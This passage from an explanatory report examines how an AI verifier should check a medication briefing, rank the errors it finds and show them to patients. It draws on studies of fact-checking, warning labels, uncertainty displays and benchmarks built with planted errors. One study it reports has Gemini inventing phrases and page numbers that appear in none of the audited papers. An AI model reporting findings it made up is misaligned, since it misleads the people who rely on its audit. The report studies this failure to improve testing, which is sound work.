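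Human fact-checkers also estimate harm, because they can't investigate every claim in circulation. Cunliffe-Jones (2026), in *Fact-checking what matters*, describes a method that fact-checkers in Europe, Africa and the Middle East have been trying since 2024. It counts only harms that others can verify, such as injury, violence or damage to a business. A false belief or a brief emotional reaction isn't enough, and there must be evidence that similar claims have caused such harm before. The fact-checkers then ask three questions:

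1. Would someone who believed the claim have a substantially false understanding of the situation? A news report that names the wrong type of plane in a crash may still give people the right idea of what happened.
2. Do enough people believe the claim to cause the harm? A consumer boycott takes thousands, but one believer was enough for an attack on a Washington pizza restaurant in a false story about child abuse.
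3. Do those people have the ability and motivation to act on it, either now or after they have seen similar claims again?

(Some claims can do harm even if nobody believes them, for example by distressing a person who has already suffered a trauma.)

Claim 63 meets all three conditions. One patient is enough, the tablets are already in the house, and a flare-up of symptoms gives the patient a motive. A wrong founding year fails the first question because it doesn't change what the patient understands about the medicine. Cunliffe-Jones presents this method as a way to choose which claims to check, but the first question already requires some evidence of what is wrong. The method therefore suits a verifier that has checked every claim and is deciding what to show.

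Cunliffe-Jones developed the method by comparing 250 inaccurate or misleading claims, some of which had contributed to harm. Researchers who studied a 2024 trial concluded that the method could help fact-checkers focus on the most urgent claims. Nobody has independently compared its predictions with what happened afterwards, and Cunliffe-Jones acknowledges that it is hard to get different people to apply it consistently. A verifier would have the same difficulty if two pharmacists gave very different scores to the same type of claim.

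An older study shows how fact-checkers made these choices less formally. Procter, Arana-Catania and colleagues (2023), in *Some Observations on Fact-Checking Work with Implications for Computational Support*, interviewed eight members of fact-checking teams at two British organisations in late 2021. One editor named spread, severity and amplification as three tests. Interviewees weighed the size of the audience against the possible harm. For example, one magazine article argued that COVID vaccines made no difference to the spread of the virus. A fact-checker thought it would probably reach fewer people than a false statistic on national television but could do much more harm.

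Amplification is the risk that a correction draws attention to a claim few people had seen. A verifier's warning can do this too, since a patient who never read line 63 will first see the 400 mg figure in the warning. The risk is worth taking for a dangerous dose, especially if the message gives the correct 40 mg first, but it is one more reason to leave a wrong founding year out of the first message.

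### When the reader's purpose is unknown

The patient asked about food, but the verifier doesn't know what they will do with the rest of the briefing. One solution is to average the harm from a wrong claim over the things that readers might do with it. If one patient in ten will rely on the stated maximum, and a wrong figure does 5,000 units of harm to each patient who does, the average is 500. A wrong founding year might do 50 units of harm to someone writing a history of the company and none to anyone else. If one reader in 100 is writing one, the average is 0.5.

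A rule based on average harm can serve an unusual reader badly. With a 95% chance that the year is wrong, the historian's expected loss is 47.5 units, but the rule withholds the verdict because most readers don't care about the year. If the reader is known, the verifier should use that reader's harm instead of the average. Otherwise, it can offer a longer list to anyone who wants one. It could also ask what the text is for, but people often don't know that in advance. The patient in the example had no plans to take extra tablets when they asked about food.

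Relevance can also change after the first message. Procter and colleagues found that fact-checkers may keep watching claims they have decided not to pursue. An article about ivermectin had been in preparation for months before the claims crossed the threshold, when people started rushing out to buy the drug. Similarly, if a verifier has stored all 100 verdicts and the patient later asks about taking another tablet, it can immediately show the verdict on the maximum dose. It would not have that verdict if it had filtered the claims before checking them.

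### Small errors and surprising truths

The rule determines whether the founding year belongs in the first message. The verifier can leave the error out of that message without hiding it completely. The mistake may still matter to the historian or to an auditor. It is also evidence about how the briefing was produced, because a system that invented a year may have invented other things. Since people can take silence for approval, a reader who finds the error without help may wonder what else the verifier left out.

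Ranking the minor error below the dose error solves most of this problem. The first message could describe the dose error and end with "1 minor error", linked to the details. This takes a second to read and gives a truthful count, though it doesn't help the historian who never follows the link. It makes sense to remove a difference completely only if it doesn't change anyone's understanding, such as a rounded figure in a sentence that says "about".

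Some true claims warrant a message too. Suppose the briefing correctly states that the medicine can turn urine orange and that this is harmless. A patient who sees it happen may not believe it is harmless and may stop taking the tablets. For supported claims, the designer can reverse the rule and multiply the chance that a reader wrongly doubts the claim by the harm of doubting it. If 30% of patients would doubt it and the harm is 20 units, the product is 6, which is enough to justify a short message confirming the claim and quoting the leaflet.

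Doubt is hard to predict, but Cunliffe-Jones lists five things that earlier research has linked to belief in a claim: plausibility, ease of understanding, repetition and fit with a familiar story, emotional effect, and a credible source. If a true claim lacks several of these, it is a good candidate for showing readers the verdict that it is true. This is an inference from research on why people believe claims, so designers should test it on readers before relying on it.

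A correction can also make people doubt true claims nearby. In the television example from Procter and colleagues, the presenters said that 90% of people in hospital with COVID were unvaccinated, while the fact-checker put the figure at about 36%. The advice to get vaccinated was still right, because vaccination substantially lowered a person's chance of going to hospital, but a correction that mentioned only the number could have weakened trust in it. A patient who learns that the briefing got the dose wrong may likewise stop trusting its food advice. The warning could include a second sentence confirming that the food advice matches the leaflet.

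### How AI code reviewers rank what they find

Programmers already use AI tools that have to choose among many findings. Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, sells a service that reviews *pull requests*, which are proposed changes to a program. In its documentation, Anthropic describes these steps:

1. Several AI agents examine the change at the same time, each looking for a different kind of problem.
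2. A verification step tests the candidate problems against how the code actually behaves, to remove false alarms.
3. The system merges duplicates and ranks the remaining findings by severity.
4. It posts comments on the affected lines and a summary of the whole review.

The system labels serious problems "Important" and small ones "Nit". Teams can set their own limits on nits. A sample policy from Anthropic reserves "Important" for problems that would break the program's behaviour, leak data or breach a policy. It allows at most five nits per review and gives only a count of the rest. A programmer can open a full table of the reported findings, sorted by severity, or expand a comment to see why the system raised it.

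Much of this would work for the briefing, as would the service's third label, for bugs that predate the proposed change. *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code*, Anthropic's March 2026 announcement of the service, describes a review of a customer's storage software that found an old bug in neighbouring code. The bug was silently erasing stored encryption keys. Nobody had asked about that code, just as the patient didn't ask about the dose. A separate label for errors outside the question would let a verifier report them without suggesting that they change the answer about food.

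The service does let teams filter first, by telling it to skip files that another program generates or problems that an automatic test already catches. This is safer than asking an LLM to judge relevance claim by claim, because people choose the categories in advance and know what the reviewer won't check. Teams can also ask for a higher standard in less important files, so that the reviewer reports only problems that are severe and nearly certain.

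All the published results for the service come from Anthropic. It reports that the share of its pull requests with substantive review comments rose from 16% to 54%. The system found issues in 84% of changes over 1,000 lines, with an average of 7.5, and in 31% of changes under 50 lines, with an average of 0.5. A review usually costs $15–25 and takes about 20 minutes. In one case, the system marked a one-line change as critical because it would have broken the login checks of a live service. The engineer said they wouldn't have caught the problem.

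Anthropic also reports that engineers marked fewer than 1% of findings as incorrect. But engineers may not rate every finding, and the announcement doesn't give the number they rated, so the share that were correct could be lower than 99%. It also doesn't give recall, so we can't tell how many bugs the system missed or how many real ones the verification step discarded.

Tests by CodeRabbit, another company that sells AI code review, suggest that finding many problems and choosing which ones to report may be separate jobs. GPT-5.6 Sol caught 69.7% of known issues, but only 31.6% of its comments were worth keeping. Claude Opus 5, in one of its higher settings, had the cleanest set of comments but caught fewer issues than any other Opus configuration the company had tested. A designer could use a model like GPT-5.6 Sol to search and a separate step to choose what to report.

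The wording of the search prompt matters for the same reason. If a designer tells the searching model to report only serious errors, it may discard a doubtful dose before any other step can check it. It is better to ask for every error, including uncertain and minor ones, and apply the harm rule afterwards. Anthropic offers programmers a related choice in the version of the tool that runs on their own computers. The lowest effort level reports only its highest-confidence findings, and higher levels cover more.

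Patients need more protection from wrong flags than programmers do. A programmer can read the code, run it and dismiss a bad comment within minutes, but a patient usually can't test a claim about a dose. The verifier should therefore have evidence for a warning before showing it to a patient, and the warning should name someone who can settle the question, such as a pharmacist.

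## What readers infer when a claim carries no flag

A verifier that ranks verdicts by harm might warn the patient about claim 63 and show nothing about the other 99 claims. If the food advice carries no flag, the patient can't tell whether the verifier found support for it, searched and found nothing, or never checked it. This ambiguity is the main objection to withholding verdicts.

The risks differ, though, and the difference matters when the claim is a maximum dose. At the rates used earlier (90% recall and a 5% false-alarm rate), a claim in the briefing has about a 0.1% chance of being false if the verifier checked it and didn't flag it, 1% if the verifier never checked it, and 1.8% if the verifier couldn't settle it.

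### The implied truth effect

In *The Implied Truth Effect*, Pennycook, Bear and colleagues (2020) found that when some false news headlines carry warnings, people find the headlines without warnings more credible, including the false ones.

The first experiment had 5,271 American participants, recruited through Amazon's site for small paid tasks. Each rated the accuracy of 24 headlines, half of them false, and the ratings were converted to a scale from 0 to 1. One group saw no warnings. For the other group, six of the 12 false headlines carried the label "Disputed by 3rd Party Fact-Checkers", which Facebook had recently introduced. The group without warnings gave false headlines an average rating of 0.220 and true ones 0.530. The group with warnings gave labeled false headlines 0.187, unlabeled false headlines 0.229, and true ones 0.542. These differences are tiny, perhaps because many participants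 overlooked the label.

In the second experiment, the researchers asked 1,568 people whether they would consider sharing each of 32 headlines, 16 false and 16 true. One group saw no stamps, another saw "FALSE" stamped in red across the picture on 12 of the false headlines, and a third also saw "TRUE" on 12 of the true ones. The table shows the percentage of headlines that participants would consider sharing.

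| Headline | No stamps | "FALSE" stamps only | "FALSE" and "TRUE" stamps |
|---|---|---|---|
| False, stamped | – | 16.1 | 13.7 |
| False, unstamped | 29.8 | 36.2 | 26.9 |
| True, stamped | – | – | 46.0 |
| True, unstamped | 40.9 | 44.5 | 35.2 |

The stamps made people less willing to share the headlines that carried them, but willingness to share the other false headlines rose by 6.4 points. Across all headlines, having no stamp in the second group increased willingness to share about as much as a "TRUE" stamp did in the third. Adding "TRUE" stamps removed the effect and even reversed it slightly, but it also made people less willing to share true headlines without a stamp.

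The researchers had told the second group that a headline without a stamp might be true or might never have been checked. Even so, 38.3% said afterwards that fact-checkers had verified the unstamped headlines, compared with only 16.0% of the third group. A developer therefore can't rely on a one-sentence disclaimer to stop patients from assuming that an unflagged claim has been verified.

### When silence is good evidence

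Readers in the second group were right, on average, to trust unstamped headlines more. Only four of their 20 unstamped headlines were false, or 20%, compared with 50% in the group that saw no stamps. The added trust was misplaced for those four. Pennycook and colleagues show with a mathematical model that a perfectly rational reader would also trust unstamped headlines more, whatever the reader believes about how often fact-checkers look at a headline and how often they err.

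A similar calculation works for the briefing. If *p* is the prevalence of false claims, *c* the share of claims that the verifier checks, *r* its recall on those claims and *f* its false-alarm rate, then

chance that an unflagged claim is false = p(1 − cr) ÷ [p(1 − cr) + (1 − p)(1 − cf)]

This assumes that the verifier chooses which claims to check without regard to whether they are true. If it checks all of them, the chance that an unflagged claim is false is the 0.1% above, and a patient is right to take the missing flag as a good sign. If it checks only 30%, the chance is still 0.74%, so the missing flag is very weak evidence. If it checks only the claims about food, a missing flag is no evidence about the dose. The patient sees the same blank space next to claim 63 in all three cases.

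Warnings can also help overall while harming some readers. Based on the second experiment's figures, "FALSE" stamps reduce the average willingness to share false headlines as long as more than about 32% of those headlines are stamped (6.4 ÷ 20.1). A verifier with 90% recall flags a far larger share of false claims. But suppose it misses claim 63 and wrongly flags three true claims. The patient sees flags on other claims but none on the 400 mg figure, and may trust that figure more than if there had been no verifier.

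### From headlines to a single document

Both experiments came from one team and used political headlines. The second usefully replicates the first with a stronger warning and a different outcome. But each headline came from a separate story, whereas a briefing has a single author. The loss of trust described earlier, in which a warning about the dose makes the patient doubt the food advice too, would be the opposite of the implied truth effect.

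There is some evidence of spillover in that direction. *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (2025), a study of labels on AI-generated images, describes earlier research in which three ways of fighting misinformation reduced belief in false information but also made people more suspicious of authentic information. That research didn't set out to compare unflagged items with and without flagged items nearby, so it isn't a failed replication of Pennycook and colleagues. But it makes it hard to predict how one flag would change a patient's view of the other 99 claims. The flag could make some readers trust those claims more and others trust them less.

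### How finely to show doubt

A system can show degrees of doubt instead of either flagging a claim or leaving it unmarked. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) asked 192 people eight hard medical questions and gave them an AI answer to each. Half of the answers were wrong. One group saw only the answers. The others also saw an estimate of the AI's uncertainty, shown as a bar for the whole answer, as a diagram with a score for each reasoning step (the "relation level"), or as red shading on individual words (the "token level"). Participants could open links or search the web before they decided.

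| Uncertainty shown for | Agreed with the AI | Confidence in own answer (1–5) | Answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.4% | 4.25 | 65.7% |
| The whole answer | 65.7% | 4.09 | 61.7% |
| Each reasoning step | 66.9% | 3.96 | 64.6% |
| Each word | 73.0% | 4.16 | 64.8% |

None of the displays made people's answers reliably more accurate. Shading individual words made people agree with the AI more often, and this increase didn't differ significantly between cases where the AI was right and cases where it was wrong. This may be because a few red words make the unshaded ones look safe, much as stamps did for unstamped headlines, but the experiment didn't test this.

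The diagram, by contrast, made people less confident in their own answers, yet they checked less. They opened a link for 31.8% of questions and searched the web for 24.7%, compared with 55.7% and 34.2% in the group that saw plain answers. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that the diagram let people judge reliability without going elsewhere. That is safe only if the scores are accurate, and language models often assign high confidence to wrong answers.

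The displays also differed in shape and in how the researchers calculated the uncertainty, so the results don't isolate the effect of finer detail. A flag on a claim falls between a shaded word and a scored reasoning step. Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) argue in *SPANUQ* that the claim is the natural level to score, because a single word rarely states a fact and a score for a whole answer doesn't locate the error. Their experiments measure how accurate such scores are, but people can still misread accurate scores.

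People misread confidence labels. In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) interviewed eight users of AI chatbots about labels such as "high confidence". Some thought a percentage meant the chance that the answer was right, while others thought it meant the share of the answer that was right or that came from the cited source. One assumed that a confident system had already verified its answer and said, "So I wouldn't need to do that". A follow-up experiment with 5,151 people found that confidence labels and sources had small effects on how people saw a chatbot, and these effects disappeared once people learned whether its answer was correct. People were sceptical of medical answers whatever the label, so a patient may be harder to reassure than someone asking about gardening.

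### Sources, explanations and contradictions

Showing evidence seems to help more than showing confidence. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) gave 308 people AI answers to eight factual questions each. Half the answers were wrong, and the researchers varied whether the answers came with an explanation, three clickable sources, or both.

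| Shown with the answer | Agreed when the AI was right | Agreed when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

(Agreement with bare wrong answers was so high because the researchers chose questions that most people get wrong.)

An explanation made people agree with the AI more often, whether or not it was right. Sources alone raised agreement with right answers and lowered it with wrong ones, but 189 of the 308 participants never clicked on a source. When the AI was wrong, people who had clicked answered correctly 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who hadn't, though this may be because more careful people click more. Including sources also made people more confident, even in wrong answers.

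Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One stated that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. People agreed with the wrong answer 69.7% of the time when the explanation contradicted itself and 83.3% when it didn't. The researchers hadn't assigned the contradictions at random, so the questions may account for some of the gap. Still, the result suggests that quoting the source beside a claim could limit the damage from a missed error. If the verifier misreads the leaflet and marks 400 mg as supported, the patient could notice that the quoted sentence gives 40 mg. Most patients would probably still miss the discrepancy, and the quotation wouldn't help if the verifier had found the wrong document.

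### AI fact-checks that failed to help

An accurate fact-checker doesn't necessarily make readers better informed. *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment* (2023) describes a randomised experiment in which people judged political headlines with or without fact-checks from a popular LLM. The LLM identified 90% of the false headlines, but its fact-checks, unlike those written by humans, didn't significantly improve people's ability to tell true headlines from false ones.

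Some participants could choose whether to see the LLM's fact-checks. Those who chose to see them were more likely to share both true and false headlines, and more likely to believe false headlines but not true ones. They may have differed from the people who declined, so this doesn't prove that reading the fact-checks caused the false beliefs. Still, the result is a concern for any design that relies on interested readers to open a report and learn from it. The LLM was also an early model, and better explanations or links to evidence might change the result.

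### Four ways to show the briefing

The verifier in the running example marks 90 claims as supported, leaves six undecided, and marks the false dose and three true claims as contradicted. The table compares what the patient would see in that case with what they would see if the verifier had marked the dose as supported.

| Display | If the verifier catches claim 63 | If it marks claim 63 as supported |
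|---|---|---|
| Flags only | Flags on the dose and three true claims | Flags on three true claims, nothing on the dose |
| A mark on every claim | "Contradicted" on the dose, among 100 marks | "Supported" on 400 mg |
| One warning and a line of counts | The dose warning, then "100 checked: 90 supported, 6 undecided, 4 contradicted" | No dose warning, and "91 supported, 6 undecided, 3 contradicted" |
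| One warning and an expandable record | The dose warning and a link to all 100 verdicts | No dose warning, and a link to a record with 400 mg as supported |

*Comparing Traditional and LLM-based Search for Consumer Choice* (2023) is the closest test of a display that flags only doubtful claims. In it, 120 people used an LLM search tool to compare cars. In the last comparison, the tool tended to give a wrong measurement. With no highlighting, 26% of people chose the right car, compared with 53% when the tool marked doubtful figures in red and 58% when it also marked high-confidence figures in green. Most people who saw red highlighting ran another search, while most who saw plain text decided after one.

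This is good evidence that a correctly placed flag changes what people do. With about 40 people per group, the gap between 53% and 58% is far too small to show that green marks help. The experiment also wasn't designed to test what happens when a wrong figure has no red mark, the case in which Pennycook and colleagues' results suggest that showing only flags works least well.

The "TRUE" stamps removed the implied truth effect, which supports putting a mark on every claim. But the researchers stamped only headlines whose status they knew, and people saw 32 headlines, one at a time. A verifier will sometimes mark a false claim "supported", and nobody in that experiment saw a false headline stamped "TRUE". The mark would probably make the error more convincing, but nobody has tested whether it would do so more than leaving the claim unmarked. A patient reading 100 marks may also miss the one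 that matters. According to *Assessing How Fact-Checks Influence Accuracy and Consensus Judgments*, researchers have paid comparatively little attention to how confirming a true statement affects later belief in it.

None of the experiments above tested a single warning shown with a line of counts. The line shows the patient that the verifier checked every claim, including the unflagged food advice. Pennycook and colleagues' second group is a reason for caution, because many people there ignored a written explanation of what a missing stamp meant. However, that explanation left open whether an unstamped headline had been checked, while a count of 100 out of 100 shows that every claim was.

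The counts don't show which claims are undecided. If the food advice or the maximum dose is one of the six, the patient should learn that from the message itself. The line also gives a count of four contradicted claims, but the patient sees only one warning. A careful patient will ask about the other three and needs a way to find them.

The people Warren and colleagues interviewed liked designs that pair one warning with an expandable record. They preferred sources that open in place to pop-ups, and they liked short excerpts showing exactly which part of a source the system had used. One admitted to skipping sources when in a rush. In Kim and colleagues' study, 61% of participants never clicked on a source, so a designer should assume that most patients won't open the record.

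The last two displays are easy to combine, and the evidence slightly favours combining them. The patient would see the dose warning, then the line of counts, with each count linked to the claims behind it. The experiment proposed earlier, in which people afterwards state the maximum dose, could include this display and some briefings where the verifier had missed the error. People could also answer again a week later. *Timing matters when correcting fake news* used the same delay for headlines tagged "true" and "false", and showed them without the tags the second time.

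### Withholding a verdict and withholding the check

Much of the objection to leaving claims unflagged applies to hiding which claims the verifier checked. A designer can disclose what was checked and still leave most verdicts out of the first message. If the patient knows that the verifier checked all 100 claims, they lose very little when it leaves out the verdict on storing the tablets below 25 °C. Without that knowledge, they can't tell whether an unflagged claim passed the check or was never checked.

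Withholding a verdict saves the patient's attention. If the verifier also doesn't say that it made a check, that saves only a line of text, and the patient could mistake a verifier that crashed before reading the briefing for one that found no errors. A report such as "Checked all 100 claims and found no errors" would let the patient tell them apart.

If a verifier checks only the 30 claims about food out of 100, its message to the patient should name what it left out, as in "This check did not cover the maximum dose". A patient who reads only "30 of 100 claims checked" can't tell that the dose is among the other 70, even though the count is accurate.

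Telling people that claims were checked also carries a risk, because some will take "checked" to mean "correct", as Warren and colleagues' interviewee did with "confident". With 90% recall, most of that trust is deserved, but the patient whose verifier missed claim 63 will have one more reason to believe the 400 mg figure. The message could add that the check misses about one error in ten and that the patient should confirm any dose with a pharmacist before changing it. It can honestly give that miss rate only if someone has measured how often the verifier misses errors like claim 63.

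## Building a test around one planted error

To measure how often a verifier misses errors like claim 63, a tester needs many texts whose false claims are known. Naturally occurring errors are hard to use because nobody has a complete list of them. *FLAWS* (Xi, Rao and colleagues, 2025), a test of error-finding in scientific papers, notes that even retraction notices often don't identify the exact mistake. A tester can instead insert a false claim, called a *planted error*, into a true text. The same text without the error is the *clean control*.

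The procedure has eight steps:

1. Choose texts like the ones the verifier will check in normal use.
2. Confirm that every claim in them is true.
3. Plant one plausible false claim in a copy of each text, and record it in an answer key.
4. Keep the unaltered text as the clean control.
5. Make versions of different lengths, with the error in different positions.
6. Run the verifier on every version without revealing which ones contain an error.
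7. Compare its reports with the answer key.
8. Score hits and false alarms together.

### Making sure the clean texts are clean

Xi and colleagues started from papers accepted at a 2025 machine-learning conference, because peer review makes serious mistakes less likely. They used only papers that first appeared online after January 2025, to reduce the chance that the models had been trained on the originals. A model trained on the original paper could detect the altered sentence without evaluating whether it is true.

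A text labelled correct may still contain errors. Peisakhovsky, Gekhman and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Grained Detection of Context-Grounded Hallucinations Using LLMs*, built a benchmark called FINAL from news summaries that earlier annotators had checked against their sources. They took 500 summaries labelled "consistent", had an LLM suggest possible errors, reviewed the suggestions themselves, and found errors in 128 of the summaries. If they had used those 128 as clean controls, the benchmark would have counted a verifier's correct detections as false alarms.

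Checking every claim in a very long document is impractical. Lovering, Ebner and colleagues (*On Finding Inconsistencies in Documents*, 2026) had financial experts plant one inconsistency in each document, using reports and books with a median length of 35,000 tokens (a token is about three quarters of an English word). The researchers expected other errors to remain, so they asked models to list every inconsistency and checked whether the planted one was included. A model limited to one answer might report a genuine error that isn't in the answer key and score zero.

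This approach works for recall, but someone still has to judge the other findings before counting them as false alarms. In 50 research papers, for example, 136 of GPT-5's 196 findings were real. Judging is also difficult, because the financial experts who graded a sample of findings initially agreed on only 58.8% of them.

A briefing of 100 claims is short enough to check in full. Assembling one from claims that pharmacists have already confirmed may take less work than having an LLM write one freely and then checking it.

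### Planting a plausible error

Planted errors that are too easy to spot make a verifier look better than it is. FLAWS used an LLM to list a paper's main claims, then change one or more passages to undermine one of them. Early attempts sometimes produced superficial or stylistic mistakes, so a revised prompt required a conceptual flaw that fitted the surrounding text and that a reader could detect from the paper alone. People reviewed 118 of the planted errors and judged 110 valid. Most of the other eight restated an assumption or limitation the paper already had.

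In *MEDEC* (Ben Abacha, Yim and colleagues, 2024), people planted errors in medical notes. Each note is either correct or contains exactly one error. For 244 real hospital notes, medical students replaced a medical term with a similar but distinct one. The new term had to contradict at least two other parts of the note, so that the note contained enough evidence to expose the error. Claim 63 would fail this requirement if nothing else in the briefing mentioned the dose. If the verifier has the leaflet, the error only needs to contradict the leaflet.

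Xi and colleagues removed easy errors by asking a fresh session of the model that wrote each error to find it, and discarding the error if the model succeeded. This left only 7% of GPT-5's errors and 39% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's. The test is harder as a result, but it no longer estimates recall on errors in general, because a model has already missed every error that remains. A tester who wants to give patients a miss rate should keep easy and hard errors in roughly the proportions found in real briefings.

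The test should also include both well-known and new medicines. Peisakhovsky and colleagues found that LLMs often missed details in a summary that were true but absent from the source. When annotators replaced those details with false ones, the models detected 88.1% of them. This suggests that the models relied partly on information from their training. They might therefore catch a wrong dose of paracetamol but miss the same mistake for a medicine approved last month.

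### Varying length and position

Many tests of how models handle long texts insert a sentence into a long document and ask the model to find it. This is called a *needle in a haystack* test. Karpinska, Thai and colleagues (2024) point out in *One Thousand and One Pairs* that the inserted sentence usually has nothing to do with the text around it, which makes it easier to find. GPT-4 Turbo scored 100% on a basic test of this kind, but a later version of the model scored only 40.2% on their test, NoCha, which asks models to judge claims about entire novels.

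Huang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Long-form RewardBench*, designed a needle test that is closer to the briefing. They were testing reward models, like the one that scored CriticGPT's reviews. The factual part of their test worked like this:

1. Gemini 2.5 answered 100 instructions at eight different lengths, from 1,000 to 8,000 tokens. (A briefing of 100 short claims might have about 2,000.)
2. GPT-4o wrote false information to fit the place in the response where it would go.
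3. The researchers inserted the false information in one copy and a similar but true statement at the same place in the other.
4. The reward model passed if it preferred the copy with the true statement.

The true insertion is a control. Without it, only the flawed copy would have an extra sentence interrupting the text, and a model could reject it for that reason. A second part of the test paired harmful phrases with harmless counterparts. Together, the two parts had 7,200 pairs.

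The researchers tested two models. The August 2024 version of GPT-4o did relatively well on responses of 1,000 to 2,000 tokens but generally got worse as responses grew longer. It also did worse on errors in the middle than near the beginning or end. The other model, a smaller classifier that produces only a score, was less affected by length but did better on errors near the end. *Are Large Language Models Reliable Reviewers?* (2026) also found that errors in the middle of financial documents were the hardest to detect.

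The number of errors may have increased with length, because the researchers made one insertion per 1,000 tokens. If all the insertions went into the same copy, an 8,000-token response contained eight errors, and noticing any one of them was enough to choose correctly. GPT-4o's decline would then understate how much harder it is to find a single error in a longer text. However, the total of 7,200 pairs suggests that each insertion may have had its own pair. One insertion at the shortest length, two at the next and so on up to eight makes 36 per instruction, and 36 × 100 instructions × 2 parts is 7,200. A test for the briefing should avoid this uncertainty by planting one error in each text, whatever its length.

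Choosing the better of two texts is also easier than flagging an error unprompted. The reward model can compare two copies, one of which should be better, and will be right half the time by guessing. A verifier gets one briefing, which may have nothing wrong with it. In the main part of *Long-form RewardBench*, GPT-4o scored 60.9% when it chose between responses but only 41.1% when it scored each one separately, partly because it often gave good and bad responses the same score, which counted as a failure.

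Testers also need to spread errors evenly through the texts. In the documents that Lovering and colleagues used, the evidence for the planted error was on average 30% of the way through, so the results are less informative about errors near the end. Placing claim 63 at the beginning, middle or end of different briefings would avoid this.

### What a failed audit can and can't show

*When Auditors Fabricate* (Parekh, Ravinder and colleagues, 2026) shows how hard it can be to explain a drop in detection. The study planted three errors in each of 150 academic papers: a typo, a reversed meaning (such as "robust" changed to "fragile"), and an absurd phrase. It then asked Gemini 3.0 Pro to find the errors in 60 of the papers.

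| Condition | Papers | Planted errors | Errors recovered | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One paper at a time | 2 | 6 | 50% | 19–81% |
| Small batches, of 7 and 3 papers | 10 | 30 | 60% | 42–75% |
| Large batches, six of 8 papers | 48 | 144 | 2.8% | 1–7% |

In the large batches, Gemini also reported phrases that were not in any of the papers, such as "telepathic squirrel" and "quantum-powered toaster", and gave page numbers for them.

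The experiment can't establish that Gemini had too much to read, because Gemini received links to the papers instead of their text. It may have failed to open some of them and invented their findings. Parekh and colleagues acknowledge this as the main weakness of their design.

The batch sizes are another reason to doubt that explanation. Gemini recovered 15 of 21 errors, or 71%, from the batch of seven papers, and the "large" batches had only eight papers each. One more paper is unlikely to explain a fall from 71% to 2.8%. Failed downloads could, and so could a build-up of earlier material if the six batches ran in the same conversation.

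We can conclude very little from the result for single papers, because there were only two. Gemini found all three errors in one and none in the other. The absurd phrases weren't independent, because "dolphin choir" made up 37 of the 60 and a model that noticed it once could have looked for it again. Gemini recovered it about as often as other absurd phrases, but the first two conditions contained only 12 such phrases.

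A better experiment would put the text directly in the prompt, start a new session for each run, and change only the number of papers. For the briefing, the tester should also log whether the verifier opened the leaflet, since the agents in Smyth and colleagues' study often left files unread. Without that record, the tester couldn't tell a verifier that never saw the correct dose from one that saw it and missed the conflict.

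The wording of the prompt can also affect the results. In a comparison using only summaries with errors, Peisakhovsky and colleagues told GPT-4o that errors were present. Its recall rose from 51% to 55%, but its precision fell from 77% to 70%. Ben Abacha and colleagues similarly tell the model that each note is either correct or contains one error. A prompt in real use wouldn't include this information, so a realistic test should use the verifier's normal instructions.

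### Matching reports to the answer key

After the verifier reports its findings, the tester has to decide whether any of them is the planted error. The loosest method is to credit the verifier for reporting an error anywhere in the text. In MEDEC, 51.3% of the test notes contain an error, so a system that always answered "error" would be right that often. Gemini 2.0 Flash correctly judged whether a note contained an error 58.1% of the time, but was right only 35.4% of the time when it also had to identify the erroneous sentence.

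The tester can score answers by location, requiring the verifier to quote or number the false claim. This is simple, but a verifier might flag claim 63 for not mentioning children without noticing the wrong dose. It might also describe the dose error correctly but quote claim 12, which implies a maximum of 40 mg. Xi and colleagues deal with the second problem by having an LLM list every passage that the error affects, then accepting any of them. A finding counts if its wording is similar enough to one of those passages or if an LLM judges that it matches. This method disagreed with two human annotators in seven of the 253 cases where the annotators agreed with each other.

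**By description.** The verifier can instead explain each error in its own words, such as "the briefing gives a maximum of 400 mg, but the leaflet gives 40 mg". Peisakhovsky and colleagues prefer this because people can reasonably mark different words for the same error, and some errors are spread across separate parts of the text. They had GPT-4o match the descriptions to the answer key, with a precision of 0.95 and a recall of 0.92 compared with human matching.

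Even a judge that accurate can noticeably change the result. If a verifier catches 90% of planted errors and the judge recognises 92% of the correct reports, measured recall is about 83% (0.90 × 0.92), not counting any matches the judge accepts by mistake. Lovering and colleagues score the quoted evidence and the description separately, then have an LLM judge the whole answer. A tester can do the same. For a dose error, ordinary code can also check that the report gives both 400 mg and 40 mg.

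The earlier check that quoted text appears in the briefing is useful here too. Parekh and colleagues recommend it because it would have automatically rejected the phrases Gemini invented.

A verifier could find nearly every planted error by flagging nearly every sentence. Xi and colleagues prevent this by allowing at most ten passages, limiting their length, and asking the model to put the most important first. GPT-5 listed the planted error in 39.1% of papers but put it first in only 9.0%. A pharmacist might read all ten passages, but a patient who sees only one warning needs it to be the dose error. The tester should record the planted error's rank as well as whether it was listed.

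### Scoring both members of a pair

A test that scores only planted errors rewards a verifier for labeling every claim false. NoCha avoids this by pairing claims. Readers of recent novels wrote 1,001 pairs, each with one true and one false claim about the same event or character. A model judges each claim separately and gets credit only if it labels both correctly. Random guessing would get credit for 25% of pairs.

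| Model and what it read | True claims judged correctly | False claims judged correctly | Both judged correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, whole book | 77.5% | 75.9% | 55.8% |
| Claude 3 Opus, whole book | 82.2% | 64.7% | 49.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, whole book | 55.3% | 83.5% | 41.0% |
| GPT-4o, five excerpts | 33.7% | 90.0% | 28.2% |

The last row shows why the rule is useful. GPT-4o with five excerpts caught more of the false claims than any other set-up in the table, but it also rejected about two thirds of the true ones, probably because the evidence for them was often elsewhere in the book. Its score for pairs was barely better than guessing.

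For the briefing, the verifier would earn credit for a pair if it flagged "400 mg" in the altered copy and didn't flag "40 mg" in the clean control. A verifier that flagged every dose claim would fail every pair. *M-GATE* (2026), a test of grammar and translation, similarly advises people writing test sentences to correct the error and try again if a model may have flagged a sentence for the wrong reason.

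A verifier can judge both claims correctly and still reason badly. Karpinska and colleagues examined 69 explanations that GPT-4o gave for correct labels and found that 15 were wrong. The verifier's description of the dose error is therefore worth checking too.

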